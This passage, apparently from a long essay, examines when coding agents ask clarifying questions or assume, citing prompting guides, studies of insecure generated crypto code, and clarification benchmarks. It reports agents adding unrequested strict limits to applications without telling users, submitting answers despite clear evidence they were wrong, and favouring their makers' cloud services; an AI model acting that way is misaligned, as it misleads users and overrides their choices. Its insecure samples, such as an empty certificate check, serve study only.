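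An example in OpenAI's 2025 text adapts well to code. A user asks for a complete business trip to London, and the assistant lists its assumptions and a $4,000 budget in a single message, then asks for corrections before booking anything. For the signing script, a similar message could be: "I'll add signing to the release job. Your certificate comes from a public CA, so I assume the key is in a device or signing service. I won't create a key or publish anything. Is that right?" The developer can answer in one word and easily spot an incorrect assumption.

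### Prompts that tell agents to keep going

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a sample prompt that told agents never to hand a task back because of uncertainty. They were to work out the most reasonable approach, continue, and record their assumptions for the user to read afterwards. The reason given in the prompt was that the agent could always adjust later. That is true of most code, but not of a release key that customers already trust.

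The same guide recommended different thresholds for different tools. An agent should ask before deleting a file or making a payment if it has even slight doubt, but ask before running a search only if it is very unsure. The sample prompt does not include this qualification.

By December 2025, OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.2 had a more balanced sample prompt, which told the model to respond to an ambiguous request by asking up to three precise questions or setting out two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. Anthropic's guide for its Claude 4 models, from the same period, offered two opposite prompts, and the company building the product could choose between them. One told Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed, using tools to find missing details instead of guessing. The other told it not to change any files until the user clearly asked it to.

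These guides are now old, and advice that suited one model may not suit the next. OpenAI describes the sample prompts in its GPT-6 guide as a starting point, based on behaviour it observed in one model, GPT-6 Astra, and tells developers to evaluate them with whichever model they use. In July 2026, Anthropic said in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its more advanced models. A product that still uses the August 2025 prompt may be correcting behaviour that its current model doesn't show.

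An outdated "never ask" instruction matters because models are supposed to obey it. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instruction outranks a guideline and can explicitly override a user-level default. In March 2026, OpenAI said it wants models to follow this order of authority even when some people would disagree with the result. The user making the signing request may not know that the company behind the product has told the model not to ask questions.

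### Interruptions and hidden costs

A good reason to write such a prompt is that people delegate work so that they can stop thinking about it. An agent that stops to ask a question just after its developer has gone home may do nothing until morning. During the day, short questions add up, especially for a developer running several agents, and at some point answering them would take longer than writing the code.

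OpenAI's 2025 text warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could also train them to approve everything automatically. In the earlier rule, each unnecessary question lowers q because the user stops reading. After 20 such questions, the user could answer "yes" to the one about the release key just as automatically.

The opposing argument is that a silent guess saves time only for the person who sees the result first. The developer gets a working script and avoids a six-minute question, but months later the security team and customers have to replace the key. Nobody connects that work with the agent's choice, so the developer still thinks well of the agent. A company that judges its agents by how quickly they finish tasks will miss this later work.

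The first argument is stronger for most coding decisions, because someone will soon notice a bad choice and can easily change it. A wrongly stored key is neither noticed soon nor easily fixed, so a sensible prompt would let the agent continue when it faces ordinary uncertainty but require an answer before it creates a production key, stores real customer data or publishes a release.

### Question tools and planning modes

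Product features can make clarifying questions much easier to ask and answer. Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the agent present a short multiple-choice form mid-task. In Anthropic's early 2026 documentation, one form could hold up to four questions with two to four options each, and the user could always type a different answer. For the signing script, the options might be a key file, a hardware device, a cloud key or signing service, and "I don't know".

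If choosing an option takes one minute instead of six, the chance of error at which a question is worth asking falls from 0.7% to about 0.1% for the production tool, and from 22% to about 4% for the laptop test. A developer who has never heard of an HSM also learns from the options that the choice exists. But someone in a hurry may choose the first option, so the agent shouldn't list a key file first just because it is easiest to code.

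Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a planning mode, in which the agent reads the repository and proposes a plan, and doesn't edit files until the user approves it. This is a good time to find a wrong assumption, because there is no code to rewrite. But if the plan includes the line "load the key from `release-key.pem`", only a user who already knows that the location is wrong will notice the mistake. The agent should list the key's location as an open question near the top of the plan.

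The security company Trail of Bits has published a set of skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent using one of them, `ask-questions-if-underspecified`, should ask the fewest questions that would prevent wasted work, with no more than five in the first round. The questions should preferably be multiple choice, with a suggested default for each, and the user can accept all the defaults with one word. The agent may read configuration files first, but it shouldn't start the work until the user has answered the essential questions or approved its stated assumptions.

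A skill like this runs only if the user or the agent suspects that the request is incomplete, and with a signing script, often neither does.

### Instruction files

A company can also answer the question before anyone asks it. Many coding agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` from the repository when they start work, and Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. A team can use these files to record facts that an agent couldn't find in the code:

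```
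## Keys and certificates
- Release key: held by the platform team's signing service. Never create one.
- Customer data: use encrypt_field in lib/crypto (KMS key "customer-data").
- Internal services: trust /usr/local/share/ca-certificates/example-corp-root.crt.
  Never set verify=False.
- Anything else about keys: ask the platform team.
```

If these lines take half an hour to write and check, they make up that time after preventing five questions that take six minutes each. They also cover gaps the model would have missed, which no rule about when to ask can do.

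The evidence is mixed on whether instruction files help in general. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) tested coding agents with and without such files, partly on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written their own. Developer-written files raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while model-generated files lowered it by about 3%. Both kinds led agents to explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, so unnecessary requirements made their tasks harder. The paper recommends including only minimal requirements.

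*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla et al., 2026) instead found that an agent worked more efficiently with the file. Lulla and colleagues tested the agent on 124 code changes from ten repositories. With the file present, its median running time was 29% lower and it produced 17% less text. The two studies used different repositories and measures, so the effect probably depends a lot on what is in the file.

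Neither result shows what happens when a file names the company's key service. A benchmark that scores code by running tests would probably not measure the benefit of naming it, since the tests can pass wherever the key is stored. The finding about unnecessary requirements still applies, and is a reason to write four lines about keys and certificates rather than copy in the whole security policy.

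The model developers now give similar advice. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* recommends that developers revisit their `AGENTS.md` files, skill descriptions and task prompts to avoid bloat. In it, Eric Provencher explains that many projects have accumulated instructions over the past year to steer models that needed more help. A newer model may no longer need a reminder to run the tests, but a team that follows this advice should keep any facts the model can't infer, such as who holds the release key.

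An instruction file can also be wrong. If the platform team moves customer data to a new KMS key and nobody updates `AGENTS.md`, the agent will use the old key without asking. A quick comparison with the Terraform files would often reveal the conflict. The model reads the instruction file as text and may not follow it, so the company still needs permissions that stop the agent from using the wrong key, and a check in the release job that rejects signatures from unrecognised keys.

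## Security code written from prompts that state no security requirements

An instruction file covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Many requests for security code state no rules, and the developer relies on the model to know that a password doesn't belong in source code or that a program should check a server's certificate. These rules apply almost everywhere, unlike one company's practice of keeping its release key in an HSM. Experiments with such requests show how often a model meets a common requirement that the prompt doesn't mention.

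### Twelve security tasks in Java

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 write Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data, storing a key and validating a certificate. Each task had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs for every wording under each of 11 prompt conditions, for a total of 23,760 programs.

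In the basic condition, the prompt described the task and asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it, but gave no security instructions. The researchers counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the Java interface that the task called for. They then used an automated analyser and a manual review to check the valid programs for 13 known kinds of misuse, such as predictable keys, hard-coded passwords and missing host name checks.

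GPT-5.5 wrote 1,019 valid programs out of 1,080, and 36.6% of them misused a security interface. Llama 3.3 did so in 58.5% of its 973 valid programs. Both newer models did better than ChatGPT, which an earlier study of the same tasks had found to misuse these interfaces in about 70% of programs.

Most of the flaws came from tasks where writing a secure program requires several decisions that the description leaves out. Neither model's code for digital signatures or public-key encryption had a detected flaw.

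GPT-5.5 still had substantial misuse in key storage, deriving keys from passwords, and opening TLS connections. For key storage, the program has to protect credentials with a password, so it must get the password from somewhere and turn it into an encryption key in a way that resists guessing. A program that encrypts the key file correctly but contains the password `changeit` counts as misuse, because anyone who has the code can open the file. The prompt may have contributed to this mistake by asking for a self-contained program, which has no configuration or user to supply a password.

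In certificate validation, every valid Llama program contained a misuse. For GPT-5.5, only 64.4% of the programs for this task were valid in the first place. A common form of the mistake in Java is a checking method with nothing in it:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

Java calls this method to check whether to reject a server, and an empty method never rejects one. It has much the same effect as `verify=False` in Python and passes the same simple test.

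Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and gave each model one attempt, with no chance to compile or run its code. A coding agent can normally reason, run its code and revise it, which would probably fix many of the invalid programs. This would help less with the misuses, since a program with a hard-coded password still runs without errors. The 36.6% therefore describes unreviewed first drafts, and an agent's finished work could be much better.

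### What extra instructions change

In another condition, the prompt told the model to act as a senior software engineer, always write secure and modern code, and avoid outdated algorithms. Misuse fell by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by only 5.2 for Llama 3.3.

Most of the other conditions added evidence in the form of five passages, which a search program chose using the task description. The collection it searched held 2,954 passages, including official documentation, security guidance, code examples and short warnings about known mistakes. The table shows the share of valid programs with a detected misuse. Some figures are calculated from the reported changes. The table gives a range for semantic search, which matches passages by meaning, because the researchers tried three versions.

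| Added to the task description | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages from a keyword search | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages from a semantic search | 5.6–14.2% | 25.8–29.5% |
| Passages a researcher chose | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| Documentation of the Java interfaces only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
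| Warnings about known mistakes only | 0% | 29.5% |

The documentation explains how to call each interface, which the models could mostly do already. Code examples helped both models more, perhaps because an example shows all the necessary steps together. With the warnings, GPT-5.5's valid programs contained no detected misuse, but the researchers wrote the warnings from the same list of mistakes they used for grading. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a specific warning, but not whether it would avoid a mistake that no warning covers. A line such as "Never set verify=False" in an `AGENTS.md` file is a warning of the same kind.

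Other experiments found smaller gains from asking for security. For *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 150 Python cryptography tasks. The insecure version encouraged a mistake, for example by suggesting a shortcut for compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code, and the secure version spelled out good practice. Seven models wrote five programs for each prompt. GPT-4o found at least one vulnerability in 76.9% of programs from the insecure prompts, 74.2% from the neutral ones and 71.7% from the secure ones.

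The secure prompts often removed the flaw they named and left others in place. A program might stop reusing a fixed random value but still not check whether the encrypted data had been altered. GPT-4o agreed with expert reviewers about 86% of the time in a sample of 210 programs, so the percentages are approximate.

Asking for security can also make a model warn the user more often. In the infrastructure experiment by Firouzi and colleagues, adding the word "secure" reduced the share of insecure outputs with no warning from 75% to 44% for GPT-4o and from 56% to 34% for Gemini. The share of fully secure outputs rose far less, so the models were mostly adding warnings to insecure code.

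### A missing skill or a missing requirement

A model may write insecure code because it can't write the secure version, or because the prompt didn't state a security requirement and the model didn't infer it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls the first a capability failure and the second a specification failure. Stating the requirement fixes only specification failures.

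Lack of skill explains most of the failures in a study of encryption code written in Rust. For *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) collected 240 programs from three older models, using two ciphers and four styles of prompt. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled, and 41% of the failures involved calls to functions that don't exist.

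One prompt style had the models explain how to generate keys and nonces securely before writing any code. Only four of those 60 programs compiled, even where the explanation was correct, so the models could state the requirement but not implement it with that library. Across all prompt styles, an analyser flagged 32 of the programs that compiled, all for crashing on an encryption error instead of handling it. Two had critical flaws, a hard-coded key and a reused nonce.

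*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence of specification failures. It combines 28 descriptions of web backends (the server side of an application) with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, then runs ordinary tests on each program and attacks it. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each of the 11 models tested in early 2025. But in some scenarios, including a discussion forum, a security reminder turned mostly insecure programs into almost entirely secure ones, so the models already had the skill to write secure code there but hadn't used it without the reminder.

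Newer results on the same benchmark are similar. With no security reminder, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a working program that withstood the attacks in 56% of tasks. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised this to 66%, and a list of the exact weaknesses the attacks would target raised it only to 69%.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, wrote functional and security tests for 307 short programming tasks. GPT-5, the best of ten models, passed all the tests of both kinds on 14.8% of the Python tasks. In a sample of failures in checking input, nine of ten programs did contain a check, but it missed the attack being tested. Telling a model to validate its input would probably achieve little in such cases, but naming the attack might help.

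Human programmers leave out unstated requirements too. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired 43 freelance developers to write the registration code for a social network, and told about half of them to store passwords securely. Eighteen first submitted code that saved passwords as plain text, and 15 of them had received no instruction about security. In an earlier version with students, nobody stored passwords securely without being told to, though students often said they would have done so for a real company.

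The freelancers had reason to think they were working for a real company, so the students' excuse can't be the whole explanation. Skill also mattered, since eight of the 43 final submissions used Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse, even after the researchers had asked for secure storage. The human and model results come from different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable. In both cases, though, a short instruction fixed many of the failures, but some of the rest could only be fixed with more knowledge.

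### Supplying requirements as the agent writes

Farinha tested whether a model writes safer code if it receives the relevant security requirements just before it starts. He had already written a security manual and turned it into a database. A server takes the description of a coding task and an assumed level of risk, and returns the requirements that seem to apply (such as "general validation of external input") but no code.

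In the first experiment, Claude Code wrote solutions to 59 of the Python tasks in DualGauge, with and without access to the server. The second experiment used the 28 BaxBench scenarios in one framework. A separate agent consulted the server and added the requirements to the prompt, and then Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single call.

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
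|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passes all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| DualGauge: passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passes both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: works | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: works and withstands the attacks | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The rise in security on DualGauge is too large to put down to chance, but the BaxBench result is weaker. The secure share of working BaxBench applications rose from 65% to 86%, mainly because five fewer applications worked. Only one more application was both working and secure. When Claude Code wrote the BaxBench applications itself, the number that were both working and secure fell from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in another. No change in this combined measure was statistically significant on either benchmark.

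The samples are small, with one attempt per task, and the BaxBench run had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point improvement. Farinha adjusted the agent's instructions during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. He also designed the manual, the database and the server, and he alone judged the causes of the failures. No outside experts have reviewed the database's content.

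The server's answers were also at least 45,000 characters long. In 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions, Claude Code saved the answer to a file and read only part of it. A shorter answer might have worked better, or at least caused fewer side effects.

### Code that is stricter than the user wanted

Six BaxBench applications worked without the added requirements and failed with them. Two contained ordinary coding errors. The other four failed because they were too strict for the tests:

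- one refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied;
- one demanded passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`;
- one rejected a request that contained an unexpected field;
- one rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

The test values were partly responsible for the failures. They included an 11-character secret, while a standard for signed web tokens calls for at least 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Farinha reran the programs that Claude Code had written, using passwords, secrets and card numbers that follow published standards. In one framework, the prompt with security requirements produced 20 working and secure applications, compared with 17 for the prompt without them. In the other framework, both produced 19. Farinha chose the replacement values after seeing the original results, so the rerun is weaker evidence than a planned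 test would be.

But developers see an application that won't start as broken. Someone testing it on a laptop may have chosen a short secret on purpose, planning to replace it before launch. The model inferred a rule that suits a production server and applied it to every deployment. An agent that requires a student to use an HSM makes the same mistake.

The model also couldn't check the secret's length, because it wrote the application in one call and never saw the secret. A coding agent with access to the environment could have checked. If the secret was short, the agent could have made the application show a warning in development and refuse to start only in production, and told the developer about both behaviors.

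Many of the features added in response to the requirements had no effect on the scores. When the prompt included the requirements, 21 of the 28 applications turned off their automatic documentation pages, 16 limited how fast clients could send requests, and five of them locked accounts after failed logins. No application written from the basic prompt did any of these. A bank might want all three, but a developer still building the application will want the documentation pages.

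In one DualGauge task, a model turned a general requirement into a specific number of its own. It was asked to compute a number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The server returned a requirement about failing in a controlled way, and in response the model wrote code that rejected any position above 100,000. Some limit was reasonable, since the version without one ran for 60 seconds on a huge input until the test stopped it. But the figure of 100,000 came from neither the task nor the requirement, so the model should have pointed out the limit in its reply.

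### No direct test of a hidden HSM, key service or company CA

There appears to be no published evaluation in which the missing requirement is clearly an HSM, a company's own key service or a company's trust store, though two benchmarks come fairly close.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests which cloud provider a model chooses when the prompt doesn't name one. Its 20 scenarios include storing passwords and access keys, and key management tasks such as envelope encryption. The study compares models from companies linked to a cloud provider with three models that have no such link.

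When writing single programs, six of the ten linked models chose their own provider significantly more often than the independent models did. The effect grew when models worked as agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 39 points more often than the independent models, while GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft's and OpenAI's about seven points more often. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't remove the preference. These figures combine all 20 scenarios, so the preference may be weaker or stronger for key management services alone.

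An early choice of provider also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file of a project, Google services made up 90% of its choices in later files for unrelated tasks. A wrong guess about the key management service could therefore bring in other services from the same provider, making the mistake harder to correct. But each agent started in an empty folder, for a user with no existing systems that a choice could conflict with. Catal and colleagues therefore measured only which provider the model preferred.

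*AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must connect to a server and validate its certificate against a fixed CA without disabling verification, so an agent that tries to fix the connection with `verify=False` would fail. But the task would test inference only if the agent had to work out which CA to trust.

The other benchmarks in this section can't replace a direct test, because their correct answers don't depend on who is asking. Patir and colleagues note that their prompts contain no deployment context, and they test only for attacks that would be unacceptable in any deployment. The request to sign releases has two correct answers, depending on the company's circumstances. Lu and colleagues looked for 13 kinds of misuse, none of which concerns whether a private key is in a file or a device. A script that loads `release-key.pem` and signs correctly could get a perfect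 score, even at a company whose certificate requires hardware.

The agent in these tests also has nothing to search and nobody to ask. OpenHands, one of the coding agents that Patir and colleagues tested, spent over half of its actions on steps such as listing empty directories and looking for a nonexistent `AGENTS.md` file. It scored worse than Codex running the same model. In a real repository, the same kind of searching might lead an agent to the company's HSM.

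Tests of AI agents in general often leave requirements unstated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A model can meet many such expectations through common sense, but it can't use common sense to work out which KMS key a shop uses for tax numbers.

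The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of p, the chance that a model's default is wrong for a particular company. The 36.6% for GPT-5.5 combines 12 tasks, including signatures, on which it made no detected mistakes. The chance that a key file is the wrong choice depends on what share of people who ask for a signing script must use hardware, and on whether the agent notices evidence of that requirement. Nobody seems to have measured either.

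A direct test could give an agent the same request in two different repositories. In the first, the release job would point to SoftHSM, which emulates a hardware security module in software. The second would contain a hobby project with no certificate. An agent that always chose hardware would fail as often as one that always chose a key file. A third repository could contain no evidence of which to choose, and a simulated user would give the answer only if asked.

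For the signing request, the grader would need to check whether the agent left a private key on the disk. For the tax-number request, it could read the key service's log to see which key the application used. For the orders script, it could run the unknown-CA test described earlier.

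## Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench, benchmarks that remove details from coding tasks

Several benchmarks already include the kind of simulated user that a direct test of the signing request would need. They remove some of the details from complete coding tasks, then compare an agent's results when it has the details, when it lacks them, and when it lacks them but can ask the simulated user. The missing details mostly concern what a program should do rather than which key or certificate it should use. But these benchmarks measure whether an agent notices that a fact is missing, which the security tests can't measure.

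### Shortening 500 bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each report comes with the project's code and tests that a correct fix must pass. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks where its code passes all the required tests. Human reviewers had already removed reports too vague to act on, so the original reports contain enough information.

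GPT-4o then rewrote every report as a short summary. Its instructions were to convey the general problem but omit enough detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One described a method that failed on byte input in Python 3 but didn't name the method, `Header.fromstring`. Vague reports from real users usually contain more than these summaries do, such as an error message or a link, so Ambig-SWE is a severe test.

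Each agent worked under three conditions:

- full: it received the original report and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask anything;
- hidden: it received only the summary, and couldn't ask anything;
- interactive: it received the summary and could question a simulated user.

GPT-4o simulated the user and had access to the full report, the discussion and the names of the files to change. If none of these contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

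### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them either the full report or the summary at random and allowing them to ask questions. An agent should ask only when it has the summary, so one that always asks, or never does, is right half the time. A neutral prompt told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and the most forceful one told them success depended on having every relevant detail.

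| Model | Correct decisions, neutral prompt | Correct decisions, forceful prompt | Full reports it questioned, forceful prompt | Summaries it didn't question, forceful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
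| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between them are still instructive. The forceful prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4, made Llama ask questions about nearly every report, and made DeepSeek-V2 less likely to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing fully described bugs. A company that changes the model behind its coding agent therefore can't assume that the old prompt will still work.

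To study the other two skills, the researchers told agents that details were missing and required them to ask, because they rarely asked otherwise. (*LHAW* uses a prompt that mentions a tool for asking the user but lets the agent decide whether to use it.) All six models then resolved significantly more tasks than in the hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate in the full condition, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. These gains measure how much the answers help an agent that has to ask, but not how often it would ask unprompted.

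The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions straight away, often about internal details that a user wouldn't know. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but both got about the same amount of new information.

Some models made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder would learn from the user which file to change and then search the code for it anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost equal amounts of information, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. On the signing request, an agent could similarly learn that the key is in an HSM and then write code that the device doesn't support.

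### A separate agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between two agents. One writes the code, while the other reviews what it is about to do and decides whether the user needs to supply something first. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, the two agents resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The two-agent rate was close to that of agents given the full reports. The two agents asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones.

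The method did less well on short programming problems. In *CONTRA*, Fang and colleagues tested it with four models. On average, it found 23.6% of the important gaps, compared with 19.3% for a model that was only given permission to ask. However, 33.0% of its questions addressed such a gap, down from 41.6% with permission alone.

A reviewing agent that knows no more about code signing than its partner may also see nothing wrong with `release-key.pem`. A company could give the reviewer a short checklist, with items such as whether the code creates a production key, but neither study tested that.

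### Which missing details matter most

The six categories of missing information mentioned earlier come from *Asking What Matters*, in which Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how much each category affects success. GPT-5 labelled the information in all 500 SWE-bench Verified reports and wrote three incomplete versions of each, leaving out different categories. The researchers ran an agent on 700 of these versions, and it resolved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% with the complete reports.

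They then trained statistical models to predict success from which categories were present. They measured each category's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference each factor makes across combinations of the others. The table shows each category's share of the total contribution.

| Category | Example of a missing detail | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
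| Error information | The stack trace | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18.4% |
| Version or environment | The Python version | 16.3% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 6.5% |

A stack trace probably helps so much because it lists the files and lines where the program failed, so the agent knows where to look. Including the expected behaviour matters less than one might think, perhaps because an agent can often infer it from the code.

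The order is only a rough guide, and it may not apply to new code. A request for a new signing script has no error message to leave out, because nothing has failed yet. The key's location would count as an environment or implementation detail, but the result of a signature test wouldn't depend on it.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In Ambig-SWE, an agent can often tell from the first message that something is missing. Gaps in deployment details tend to appear later, for example when the agent opens the release job and finds a tool it doesn't recognise. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests agents on gaps that appear partway through a task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, published it in April 2026.

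HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks in large real codebases, and half from BIRD, in which an agent answers a question by writing an SQL database query. Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of the Verified problems. Memorised fixes may also have helped some agents in Ambig-SWE's hidden condition.

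Trained annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory detail that the agent must resolve before it can complete the task:

- 42% are missing details, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick;
- 36% are ambiguous, such as an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately" when several methods would work;
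- 22% are contradictory, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

Agents usually discover a blocker only once they are working. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database or its documentation, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. A planning mode that collects every question before the agent has explored the environment would therefore miss most blockers.

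The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns a prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad request to clarify the requirements gets no answer, and a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one. When people checked these judgements, 97% of the questions Llama had accepted were relevant, and it had accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

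### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions separately from its code. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that it asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, which is too high for an agent that asks so many unhelpful questions. If the agent found the same four blockers with four questions, its Ask-F1 would be 89%.

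Ask-F1 is simpler than the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking, because it treats all questions as equally burdensome and all blockers as equally serious. A question about the wording of a warning counts as much as one about whether admin users keep a special privilege.

### What happened when agents had to ask

The next table gives the main results. A model solved a task if at least one of its three attempts passed.

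| Tasks and model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
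| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The success rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker. Suppose a database task has four blockers and an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each one. It would find all four in 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts would succeed 36% of the time. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3%, so an agent can find most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks.

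Software tasks had 3.6 blockers on average, but GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 questions per task. It tended to act confidently on wrong assumptions. In one database task, for example, it had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.7 questions per software task, but about three quarters of them were not about the blockers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also more likely to recognise that it was stuck, though it didn't always act on this. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information despite having the `ask_human` tool. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. A tool for asking for help may be more effective when the obstacle produces an error message. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked agents with faults such as read-only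 folders, and found that an escalation tool cut the share of runs that used up their step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%.

Trinh and colleagues also report scores for some newer models. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, up from about 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall on them rose from 27% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%, up from 9%, but its recall stayed at 35%. A model's ability to notice gaps can therefore improve greatly or hardly at all from one release to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer generations, which may do better.

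### Why guessing always fails in HiL-Bench

The seven criteria for each blocker include that it must prevent a correct solution and have exactly one right answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer in the task's files. It must also not be able to guess it, so annotators reject common defaults such as three retries or port 8080. As a final check, the reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they couldn't ask.

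In the terms of the earlier rule, p is therefore almost 1, because the agent's default is nearly always wrong, and q is 1, because the simulated user always knows the answer. L is the value of the whole task. A well-aimed question is then always worth asking, and the only difficulty is noticing that there is something to ask. HiL-Bench tests that skill thoroughly, but it can't show when a sensible assumption would be better than a question, because it excludes every case where an assumption would work. An agent that guesses fails even if it states the guess at the top of its reply.

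The location of a release key would not qualify as a blocker, because there are only a few plausible locations and a certificate in the repository may show which is correct. The name of a company's KMS key might qualify, but only if it appeared in no file. An agent that scores poorly on HiL-Bench might therefore still handle the signing request correctly by searching, and one that scores well might ask before it searches.

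The missing details in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are much easier to guess. The benchmark removes one to three details from each of 419 short programming problems, such as how to break a tie or what to print when there is no solution. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems. When details were missing and it could ask questions, it asked only 0.7 per problem and still solved 41.1%. It must have guessed many of the details correctly, or written code that didn't depend on them.

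### Training models to ask

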